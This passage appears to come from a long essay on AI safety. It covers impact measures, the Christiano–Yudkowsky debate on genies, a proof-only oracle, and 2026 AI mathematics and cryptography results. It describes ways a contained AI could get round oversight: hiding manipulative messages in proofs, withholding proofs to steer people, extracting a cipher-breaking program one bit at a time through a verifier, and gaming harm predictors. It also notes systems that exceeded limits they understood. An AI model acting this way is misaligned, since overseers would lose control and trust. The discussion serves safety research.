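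Shah said that he had not proved this and that his argument wasn't strong enough for everyone to accept. He still believed it, and wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain how the measure avoided the problem.

One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enough about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its physical effects would have been the same. A measure that does not depend on values gives AlphaGo the same score in both cases, so it either permits a catastrophe in the imagined world or forbids a harmless program in the real one.

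Suppose an AI may carry out any plan whose impact score is below a threshold T. The AI is useful only if T is higher than the score of at least one worthwhile plan, and safe only if T is no higher than the score of any catastrophe. Both conditions can hold only if every catastrophe scores higher than the lowest-scoring worthwhile plan. Shah in effect doubts that anyone can build a scale that meets this requirement without using human values.

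Requirements for an impact measure can easily omit usefulness by accident. Turner had published a list of properties that a good measure should have. Shah imagined a task worth at most 1 point and a penalty of 2 points for doing anything. The AI would never act, yet by Shah's count the penalty satisfied everything on Turner's list except the requirement that the measure rest on a clear, universal concept. He thought even that failure was debatable, since "any action that differs from inaction has an impact" is quite a natural idea.

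He also gave a practical example, the design of a robot to care for elderly people. He guessed that Turner's measure would either stop an AI from producing the design or allow some other plan that ended in catastrophe. One of his reasons was that people might learn from the design how to build a dangerous AGI.

Turner replied that an AI can win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. Real catastrophes, he argued, destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals, and human goals do not usually take the form "never lose even once". Another participant suggested that never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, might be a goal of that form. Turner agreed that his measure would not detect suffering inside the AI's own computations, but he doubted that this goal was all or nothing, because people would still want less suffering after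 some had occurred.

Turner also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, which he had yet to see. He considered Shah's pessimism premature, since Turner had worked on the method alone for only two months, and not seeing how to do something doesn't show that it is impossible. Shah answered that failing to think of counterexamples would not change his mind, because a safety claim has to cover every case. Shah's pessimism is speculative as a prediction about future research, but it is a good reason not to trust a particular measure with a system that can find loopholes its designers missed.

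They also disagreed about whether Turner's measure was independent of human values. If people dislike an action, they are more likely to switch the AI off, which changes what the AI can achieve, so the penalty discourages such actions. Shah said that the more the method relied on this, the more it depended on human values. Turner replied that nobody had to supply those values as an input. He later abandoned his own list of properties and thought Shah's three were about right, though one can accept them as aims without agreeing that they conflict.

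Krakovna agrees with Shah. On AXRP she says a measure that is both useful and independent of values is "probably not possible". She mentions Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but someone may mind a lot if it is special in some way. She isn't sure how much she likes the example, and she doesn't think dependence on values matters very much. Designers could include preferences in how the measure represents the world, or give some lost options more weight than others. She admits that learning those preferences might be no easier than learning human values in general. Still, a separate impact penalty might be easier for people to inspect than one large learned goal.

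Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) that an impact measure would have to capture basically everything people might care about to make a training goal safe, and he sees no point in a measure that does. A penalty in the training goal also doesn't help much if the trained system ends up pursuing a different goal.

Hubinger proposes using the same mathematics to check whether an AI's way of pursuing goals is value-neutral, meaning that it helps every goal in some chosen set equally. Attainable utility preservation averages the size of the changes across goals, whereas Hubinger uses their standard deviation to measure how unequal they are. Suppose one AI would improve three goals by 5 points each, and another by 10, 5 and 0. The average is 5 for both, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 4.1 for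 the second. The second AI could be perfectly obedient and still move the world towards the goals it is better at achieving, such as those that are easy to specify.

A commenter points out that a test of neutrality will make every AI look biased if it includes a goal no AI can help with, such as building a perpetual motion machine. Somebody has to decide which goals to include, so even this test needs some judgement about what matters.

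### Paralysis inside a single task

Shah's conflict brings back, within the narrow task, the doubtful situations that the narrow-task reply was meant to spare the AI from judging. If the measure is defined without human values and the threshold is strict enough to be safe, the AI may reject the cancer cure and the care robot because they change too much. If designers raise the threshold until the AI acts, some harmful plans may fall below it. If designers use human values to separate good changes from bad ones, the AI has to decide whether a shift in the balance between old and young counts as damage, which is the question that stopped it in the hospital.

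This problem is smaller for smaller tasks, because a task that changes very little allows a threshold so low that most catastrophes would exceed it. In a later discussion, one participant suggested, with low confidence, that designers may only be able to have two of three things: large effects, very few assumptions about values, and no need to say in advance which parts of the world count. Designers who choose a narrow task give up large effects. Shah's conflict is therefore much more serious for a cancer cure than for a copied strawberry, at least until someone uses the knowledge that made the copy possible.

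Another participant in the discussion of Turner's list thought low impact suits a world in which people have decided not to transform anything and fear doing so by accident. This participant considered such a world unlikely because people will probably want AI to help them manage rapid change, and that help may have as large an impact as the disasters they fear.

Arbital suggests a fallback for tasks with some large effects. The AI lists the effects it expects in order of size, and people say which ones they accept. For a cancer cure, they might accept healthier patients and a larger population, and the AI would minimise all other effects. This uses human values, but people supply them only for one task and for effects large enough to be listed. It would be a reasonable compromise if people could review the whole list.

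Yudkowsky doubts that human checkers could reliably catch an AI's catastrophic side effects. In the comments on *Low impact*, he imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440. If the AI notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it 1,000th, the effect gets through unless the AI waits for the checkers to reach it. He fears that any procedure strict enough to catch disasters would produce a huge number of false alarms.

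Christiano would instead train the AI to predict which changes people would call a problem. It wouldn't need separate training on impact, because it could use "big change" as a clue to "important change". If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it should predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. He also thinks a learned predictor would fit existing systems more easily than a hand-designed measure of impact.

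His argument shows that the predictor should be no worse than an impact measure, but that may not be good enough. Suppose a plan has 1,000 big effects, of which 10 matter. An AI that knows only the size of the effects cannot tell which 10 matter, and Yudkowsky's team would get through fewer than half of the 1,000 in a day. To shorten the list, the AI has to know more about what people care about. Christiano expects that a poor predictor could still behave well by taking its uncertainty into account. But if that means waiting for an answer about every doubtful effect, the predictor behaves like a value-conservative AI and can be paralysed in the same way.

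Yudkowsky wants an explicit account of low impact because he doesn't expect the first powerful AIs to be good enough at learning for people to take such predictions for granted. An AI trained only on examples might also learn a strange version of the concept that works until the AI gains new options. If people understood the core of the concept, they could be more confident about what the AI would do then.

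### The pseudo-genie

The two men had the same disagreement on a larger scale in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AI, at the end of 2015. Christiano argued that giving an AI only short-term tasks chosen by people buys "relatively little safety at a great cost". His main argument converts a safe genie into what he calls a pseudo-genie:

1. Take a genie that is safe as long as people answer its questions and can intervene.
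2. Whenever it would consult someone, let a random draw decide whether it really does. In a similar design, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* gives a probability of 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000.
3. The rest of the time, the AI predicts what the person would have said and acts as if they had said it.
4. If its predictions are right, it does what the original genie would have done. It can therefore cause a catastrophe only if it predicts wrongly or if the original would have caused one too.

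Christiano calls the last step his weak claim. His strong claim is that, if the people behave sensibly and the original genie is safe, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could lead to catastrophe. He sets aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person.

If the argument works, consulting people every time protects them only against errors of prediction. Christiano expects most of those errors to be harmless. An AI that misjudges its user regrettably does something the user would not quite have chosen, but it does not start pursuing an alien goal. It is very unlikely to predict that the user would give an order likely to kill them. He does not see why "the user would lose control of these machines" should be much harder to predict than "the user would die".

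The amount of consultation needed could grow very quickly, because people making long-term decisions will need advice from AIs, and those AIs will need people to make decisions for them. If every decision required three others, there would be 81 decisions four levels down.

Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong" (Yudkowsky 2015, a dated copy of his reply). A person's answer to the hundredth question may depend on having dealt with the first 99, but the pseudo-genie has only imagined most of those exchanges. His larger doubt was whether the kinds of genie people ought to build could reliably predict human answers at the most critical moments.

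Christiano had said that he didn't see how an AI could carry out instructions well without predicting its user about as well as a pseudo-genie must, since avoiding harm seems to require predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky answered that a cautious, low-impact AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He considered this "plausibly a LOT easier" than predicting human judgements fully, though still not easy. He proposed telling the AI to avoid affecting things needlessly and to report any large effects it expects. The AI would then avoid some harmless effects and ask some pointless questions, but it wouldn't have to decide what counts as harm.

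He also objected to the words "obviously and badly wrong" in the strong claim. Suppose a person can look inside ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The mistake seems absurd to the person, but the guess was sensible given what the AI knew. Human values may contain similar surprises that show up only in new kinds of cases.

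Small errors could also add up. Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of saying something vital in each round of instructions. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will leave it out every time, and each omission looks reasonable. Over 100 independent rounds, though, a real person would have about a 63 per cent chance of saying it at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would assign a higher probability to the person saying it as the rounds went by. That helps if there is a clear last chance to speak up, but not if things get slowly worse over a million simulated rounds.

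Christiano (2016) returned to the burrito example and distinguished two ways of defining a burrito. He had no hope for an AI that extends the concept "burrito" to new cases as people intend. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a reliable judge would accept if given enough time. If the judge examines only 1 per cent of the burritos, it can use fifty times as much computing power on each as the AI used to make it, while increasing the total computing power by only 50 per cent (0.01 × 50 = 0.5).

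Christiano thought a judge modestly more powerful than the maker would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain and called this the biggest open problem for his approach. Yudkowsky thought it should be much simpler to stay close to known good burritos than to build a judge that can recognise every poison, including ones its builders have never heard of.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that human values are complex, and by the end they mostly agreed on the weak claim. They disagree about how well the AIs people should build will predict human judgements, and whether small mistakes stay small. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle that one faulty seal can destroy, and suspected that Christiano did not feel the danger the same way. Christiano thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research.

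Both of them thought that an AI could be safe with much less than a complete account of human values, but neither defended the strictest form of the second premise, that the AI needs no values at all. For Yudkowsky, this seems to retreat from his statement that no wish smaller than an entire morality is safe. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one applies to a device like the Outcome Pump, which searches without restraint and without consulting people. A cautious genie limits its search, avoids large effects and checks the rest with people. The second premise then depends on how well those safeguards work, so it is harder to establish than it first appears.

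### What language models know and what they do

Unlike the Outcome Pump, a current language model can understand a sentence, and if someone asks it to help get their mother out of a burning building, it assumes that she should come out alive. In a May 2024 preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says he never claimed that a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict human values, although some readers had taken the essay that way. He says the complexity of those values matters because of what a superintelligence would have to want.

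Better understanding still helps Christiano's side, because it lets designers predict human objections without writing the predictor by hand. In a small example, Overman and Bayati used a language model's ratings to set the penalty in text adventure games. They named the criteria but did not have to spell out everything that counts as harm.

The same experiment illustrates the gap between knowing and acting. The model's ratings of actions reduced violations only when the researchers made the agent's choice of action depend on them, and even then the agent committed some avoidable violations. Some current systems have also understood a limit and exceeded it anyway.

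Using the predictions to choose actions creates another problem. In the exchange about genies, Christiano accepted that something may go wrong if an AI optimises its plans to get past the predictor, but he thought such optimisation should never happen. Yudkowsky later warned that a search for plans people would approve may find one they approve by mistake. Any agent that chooses actions partly for their low predicted harm is doing this kind of search to some extent. A superintelligence designing a new organism would have far more room to exploit errors in the ratings than an agent in a text game, which has only a few moves to choose from at a time.

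Arbital's warning about toy systems, whose test problems resemble their training problems, also applies here. A language model has learned from many human judgements about fires, patients and burritos, so it should do well on narrow tasks made of familiar steps. But it has no such judgements to learn from about copying a strawberry cell by cell.

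## Whether valuable tasks with a small footprint exist

The first premise of the narrow-task reply is that some valuable tasks change little that people care about. A task's value footprint consists of what the goal changes, what the means change, and what people later do with the result. It helps to test these three parts separately.

### Four tasks

Proving a stated theorem in a formal system has almost no footprint until someone uses the theorem. A formal system is a language with fixed rules of inference, so a computer can check a proof line by line. The AI succeeds if its proof passes, and nothing else in the world has to change. The webcam problem from the strawberry example doesn't arise, because the checker examines the proof itself and not a picture of it. The AI uses computing time and electricity to find the proof. Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis catastrophe shows that even these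 have no natural limit. People can set one by allowing a few hours on a given machine and accepting that the AI may fail, but this works only if the AI respects the limit.

Predicting a protein's structure means working out the shape a chain of amino acids folds into. Doing so changes only a file of coordinates, which a system built solely for this task can produce. No program can certify the prediction as it can a proof, so someone may have to check it by measuring the real protein, which is ordinary laboratory work. The prediction is useful because a chemist can use it to look for a molecule that fits the protein, which might disable a virus or poison someone.

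The goal of a cancer cure is the change people want. Much of that change is easy to judge, since nearly everyone agrees that the patient should live. Developing and using the cure raises the same questions as the heart drug did, about trial volunteers and the balance between old and young. Doctors and governments also have to decide who gets the cure and who pays for it.

People could make this task smaller by asking only for a molecule that kills tumour cells in a dish and spares the healthy cells beside them. Neither the goal nor the means would then involve patients or volunteers. But they would be involved again as soon as someone used the molecule, so most of the footprint would only be postponed.

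Copying a strawberry is also a modest goal, but it involves experiments on living cells that nobody has tried before. Most of the value and most of the danger come from the knowledge left over about how to build other organisms.

| Task | Changed by the goal | Changed by the means | Changed by later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | A proof exists | Computing time | Depends on the theorem |
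| Predict a protein's structure | A file of coordinates exists | Computing time, some laboratory work | New drugs or poisons |
| Cure a cancer | Patients live | Risks to volunteers | Health spending, the age of the population |
| Develop the technology to copy a strawberry | Two strawberries and a method exist | New experiments on living cells | New organisms of many kinds |

Destroying the AI's notes would keep the last footprint small, but it would also destroy nearly everything that made the work valuable.

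### The proof-only oracle

Yudkowsky describes an oracle whose output people throw away in this way. They give it a theorem, and it may answer only with a proof in higher-order logic, a widely used formal system. A simple verifier program checks the proof inside a sealed-off part of a computer, outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, and then deletes the proof. The oracle runs in a shielded box and does not know the verifier's exact code.

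The deletion matters because a long proof has room for other things, such as a message that manipulates its reader. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, a 1,000-page proof holds 24 million bits, but only one bit reaches people. Yudkowsky thinks an oracle this constrained might be "cognitively containable", which means that people know about every kind of option it has.

If nobody can hack the verifier, a 1 is trustworthy however devious the oracle is. A 0 is much less informative, because the theorem may be false, unprovable or too hard, or the oracle may have withheld a proof. An oracle that could prove 100 theorems could produce any of 2^100 patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold. So it can still influence people a little, but it can't convince them of a false theorem.

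Without a verifier, people have to judge the proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that test whether AI can write correct proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether such proofs are right without expert review. Experts also struggle to judge them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, and a verifier would reject both kinds of error.

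Yudkowsky complains that his oracle does too little. Nobody has proposed a way to save the world by knowing which theorems follow from the standard axioms of set theory. Saying that humanity should build only oracles of this kind wouldn't help, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to keep to that indefinitely, and the oracle has no obvious use that would stop someone from building a more dangerous AI. He therefore poses the open problem of finding an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still perform a task useful enough to prevent catastrophe.

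Yudkowsky's test is much stricter than it needs to be for answering the paralysis objection. An AI that did ordinary useful work would refute the objection even if it saved no one from catastrophe, so the proof-only oracle may refute it while failing Yudkowsky's test.

### AI mathematics in 2026

The oracle was a thought experiment, but AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of it, on subjects such as how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing used to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of another OpenAI model. Astra then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can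 check proofs.

This leaves people much less to check. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post by noze, points out that anyone checking whether the Lean code proves what OpenAI announced has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. In its files, OpenAI described the release as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an "internal frontier model" and puts the average computation at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

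Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean proofs.

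A Lean proof proves only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

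OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Such a proof is part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If that is right, the computer checked the proof correctly, but people misdescribed what it proved. Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the formal goal is the intended one, though this requires mathematical judgement rather than a theory of human values.

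General models produced these results. Astra is OpenAI's flagship, and Anthropic's published mathematics came from versions of Claude, its general assistant. OpenAI says that nearly every October manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, treats that claim as unverified until others can run the model. For Navier–Stokes, however, OpenAI used about ten thousand cooperating agents for almost four days, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* in the Czech business daily e15.

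So the successes of 2026 show that the theorem task is possible at a superhuman level, at least in some fields, but not that a system confined like Yudkowsky's oracle could do it. OpenAI also published the proofs in full, whereas no one would ever read his oracle's proofs.

### Value without a footprint

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) makes the usual case for AI mathematics, which is that it could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That fits the earlier worry that more valuable tasks have larger footprints. If they do, the first premise would fail for any task worth much.

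Part of this argument is true by definition. A value footprint includes welcome changes, so a task that changed nothing anyone cared about would be worthless. But a value-conservative AI abstains only where human values are unclear, and the value of a large change can be clear. For example, people can prefer that a bridge stay up without settling any deep question. The reply therefore needs only tasks whose welcome effects are large and whose effects of unclear value are small.

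Proofs about machines are probably the best candidates. Suppose an aircraft maker wants to know whether its control software could ever shut down both engines at once in normal flight. A proof that it can't is very valuable because it keeps the world as people already expect it to be, and the proof-only oracle could supply the answer in a single bit. Companies hope to sell such guarantees for chips, aircraft software and nuclear power stations, according to e15. A guarantee covers only what the engineers wrote down, so the proof wouldn't catch a mistake in their specification. But specifying one aircraft is much easier than specifying everything people value.

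Reassurance about encryption is similar, because someone who learns that a code is stronger than they feared can simply keep using it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. Three of the papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the current standards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

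A defender of the premise might also point to theorems that nobody will ever apply. Many people want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, whatever follows from it, and in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof made with Claude's help. This example is weaker than it looks because people care who solves a problem as well as whether it is solved, much as Shah imagined for the game of Go. When the French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin opened OpenAI's October release, he found that it had settled 16 problems he had worked on for years, and e15 reports that he cried so hard he woke his daughter. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

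The aircraft proof also has a hidden footprint, because companies can use verified proofs to train stronger AI models. Such proofs make excellent training data because they contain no logical errors. Asking the question doesn't commit a company to training on the proofs, so it could choose not to. Deleting the proofs, as in Yudkowsky's design, would prevent this training.

### Dual-use results

The other paper in Anthropic's set shows why a clean task can still have a large footprint. It describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is far from practical, since even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. An independent panel of 21 researchers agreed that current systems are safe but considered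 it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

This task is hard to fault, since people can state the question exactly and the main claims have Lean proofs. But the answer matters for the security of messages and payments around the world. People can't avoid this problem by asking only for reassuring results, because they don't know beforehand whether a search for weaknesses will find any, and a search that finds none is useful only because it could have found one.

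On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's announcement, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal bodies warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. It is unclear how significant this other discovery is. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

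The discovery has consequences even if nobody uses it in an attack. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer codes. Its guidance asks them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that replacing encryption can mean replacing equipment, and that many organisations don't know which methods they use.

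Delay gives only partial protection, because intelligence agencies already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. A method found in ten years could therefore expose messages sent today. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that thieves might steal any code-breaking algorithm the AI companies discover.

Deleting the proofs would help less than one might expect. Suppose someone wants a program that breaks a certain cipher, and suppose such a program exists, padded to exactly 10,000 bits. They can extract it from the proof-only oracle one bit at a time:

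1. Ask for a proof that some program of this length, starting with 0, recovers the cipher's key within a trillion steps.
2. If the verifier returns 1, keep the 0. If it returns 0, ask the same about programs starting with 1.
3. Keep whichever first bit worked, and repeat the question for the second bit, and so on to the end.

Each bit takes at most two questions, so if the oracle can find the proofs, 20,000 answers are enough to spell out the whole program without showing anyone a proof. If several programs would work, the oracle could influence which one people got by withholding some of its proofs from the verifier. The verifier only protects people from false theorems, so they could still be harmed by true ones that they were unwise to ask about.

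Some alarming theorems would be harmless in practice. A proof that P = NP would mean that, in a loose theoretical sense, a computer can find the answer to any problem about as easily as it can check one, so most encryption would be breakable in principle. But the proof might give no usable method, or one too slow to matter. The proof's footprint depends on whether it gives a practical method, and people may not know that until they have read it.

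### Leaving the later choices to people

The obvious defence of the narrow-task reply is that the AI proves the theorem or designs the molecule, and people decide what to do with the result. The AI never has to judge whether a weaker code is good for the world, so it isn't paralysed.

This works only if the AI disregards how its results are later used. Otherwise, a value-conservative AI would have to consider how a proof about lattices might affect banks, armies and dissidents before proving it. It would often abstain, for the same reason as in the hospital. People therefore have to decide in advance that the AI should ignore later use entirely, or consider it only for certain subjects, such as cryptography and dangerous microbes. That decision is also a judgement about values, but people can make it slowly, argue about it in public and change it.

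The cryptographic disclosures offer some evidence that people can handle the later choices. Companies told the government privately instead of publishing an attack. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others then jointly backed the move to stronger codes. This gave people some time to repair their systems.

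But very few of them had a say. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details yet. Everyone else has to trust that those who know will choose well. Some mathematicians suspect, without proof, that AI companies are hiding results about encryption or selling them to governments, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. Yudkowsky's worry about moral hazard applies here, because secret knowledge of a weakness is a constant temptation to exploit it.

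Speed is another difficulty. If one expert needed a week for each of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release, checking them all would take more than seven years. A committee of five physicists was responsible for deciding what to do with the Yang–Mills proof, and they planned to withhold its 1,147-page explanation until they understood it. Once they released the Lean code, other groups used AI agents to produce similar explanations within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. This caused no known harm, but a committee that hoped to withhold a dangerous method while publishing its proof would have failed just as quickly.

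People may not be choosing the tasks. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the very specific questions in the October release, and suggest that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. A task-directed AI is supposed to let people choose the goals. If a model picks thousands of theorems and people see only the answers, they have given up part of that choice and some control over which dual-use results will exist.

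So leaving the later choices to people answers the paralysis objection. The unclear questions remain and can become more urgent, because an AI that never hesitates may produce results faster than people can decide how to use them. How much this matters depends on the task. An aircraft maker can act on a proof about its engines without facing any hard choice, but a new way of building organisms would leave people with more hard choices than their institutions can handle.

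Pivotal acts don't allow such postponement. These are single tasks meant to prevent catastrophe, and Yudkowsky had them in mind when he asked for a limited AI that could still do enough. He expects that soon after one group builds a powerful AI and makes it safe, perhaps three months or two years later, another group would build an unsafe one. To prevent this, the act would have to change what companies and governments all over the world can do, including those that never agreed to it. Designers could still try to limit the damage from the AI's methods and make sure that it stops afterwards, but they couldn't make the intended effect small without defeating the purpose of the task.

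## Building systems that are superhuman in one domain

The third premise of the narrow-task reply is that a system can be capable enough for its task and yet do no more than the task. The simplest way to satisfy this premise would be to build a system that is strong only in the areas its task requires, and some such systems already exist. The best chess programs beat every human player but can't do anything else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold transformed the study of proteins by predicting their structures, but it can't plan an experiment or decide what anyone should do with a protein.

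*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) counts both as narrow AI and distinguishes narrow from general AI by what people can predict. Everyone can predict that a top chess program will only play chess, even though nobody can predict its moves, or they could beat it. With a general model, people may not be able to predict even what kinds of things it will be able to do. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it acquired many abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended. The narrow-task reply needs systems that may surprise people within their task but not outside it.

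Like the broomstick filling the cauldron, a chess engine tries to maximise its objective, in this case its chance of winning. This does no harm, because its only options are legal moves. It can't guard its off switch, because its model of the game doesn't include the switch or the person beside it. So its designers didn't need an impact measure or mild optimisation.

Narrow training works best where there is plenty of data or a clear score. AlphaFold's designers could train it on the many protein structures that laboratories had already measured. A game has an undisputed winner, and a program can play against itself as often as the available computing power allows. Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* how the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

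Aguirre thinks that engineers could probably construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and then train a narrow system to do it better. Such tasks include a great deal of useful work, but not the strawberry task, which no person can do. There are no data on pairs of strawberries with matching cells. Engineers could in principle score an attempt with a microscope, but they would have to grow a fruit for each attempt. A laboratory that grew a thousand trial strawberries a month would need 83 years to reach a million trials, while a game-playing program can play a million games in days. Simulated trials would be faster, but accurately simulating a growing strawberry would require much of the biology that the AI is supposed to discover.

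### Two obstacles to limiting a general system

Designers who need more than a chess engine might start with a general system and limit the abilities that the task doesn't require. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, sees the appeal of this approach because if an AI never runs a dangerous search, nobody has to make sure that the search returns a safe answer. But he names two obstacles.

One difficulty is that skill in a particular domain may come from machinery that serves every domain. An AGI has no separate, handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers can't set one to a high level and the other to a low one. Biology and politics may be no easier to separate, if the AI uses the same machinery to plan experiments as it would to plan an election campaign. Yudkowsky objects similarly to proposals to remove an AI's "drive" or "emotion", which don't correspond to any part of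 an agent that maximises expected utility. To find a limit that is easy to impose, designers would have to understand the AI's inner processes well enough to see which of its abilities are naturally separate.

The other obstacle is instrumental convergence, which gives even an AI that only has to make strawberries a reason to get around a limit on its abilities. Yudkowsky expects this to happen in many places, and designers would presumably have to prevent it in every one, even in subprocesses such as the broomstick's memory manager.

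Both obstacles arise from narrowing a general system, so they don't count against chess engines, but they do make it risky to generalise from chess engines to harder tasks. In 2026 general models produced the most striking results even in theorem proving, where a specialised system ought to do well. This may only reflect where companies invested, but it is not encouraging for anyone who hoped that specialised systems would naturally take on difficult scientific work.

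### The behaviourist genie

An AI might be much better at reasoning about matter than about minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task-directed AI that understands physical objects and technology extremely well, but whose designers have barred it from modelling minds in any more detail than a list of approved models allows. Arbital suggests elsewhere that such a genie might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology while having only a crude idea of what its programmers were thinking.

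This restriction would deal with several dangers. An AI that can't model its programmers in detail can't work out how to manipulate them. It also can't commit what Arbital calls mindcrime. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a mind, which the AI could harm by running or deleting it. The AI also wouldn't think about distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, and would find it somewhat harder to improve itself.

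Arbital describes two ways to build it. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is about to become one about minds, and switches to an approved model. It needs a test that recognises computations that are certainly not persons. The test must cover everything the AI might compute and have no loopholes, yet still let enough useful work through. The AI would also have to notice when it was modelling people indirectly, and people have affected nearly everything it might work on. For example, the price of steel depends on what buyers expect, and a laboratory's temperature can depend on when its staff go home.

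In the second design, the AI uses only algorithms that its designers understand and doesn't improve itself. People could then approve each new subject by hand and never approve the manipulation of programmers. But Arbital suggests that the AI might ask once a second to open a new subject involving people. That would be 86,400 requests a day, nearly 200 times what Yudkowsky's ten imaginary checkers could handle.

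The restriction would also remove much of what makes a task-directed AI attractive. Asking good questions and previewing a plan both require some understanding of what people think. The restriction would also rule out Christiano's proposal, in which the AI predicts what people would call a problem. Arbital concedes that the restriction is very severe and blocks several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value.

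A commenter on the page would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world were very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people can more or less control until it starts thinking about them. In the commenter's view, something would be deeply wrong with such an AI and would probably cause trouble in another way. This is a fair point about an AI with the wrong goal, which could do enormous damage with matter alone, but it is less convincing about manipulation, because an AI that doesn't understand people would be bad at manipulating them.

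Developers have meanwhile gone in the opposite direction by training language models on human writing, so these models learn a good deal about how people think long before they can do any laboratory work.

### Many bounded services

Generality could also come from a collection of systems instead of a single one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing an aircraft part or testing a program. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could come to do anything an AGI could do, without any single agent that has open-ended goals.

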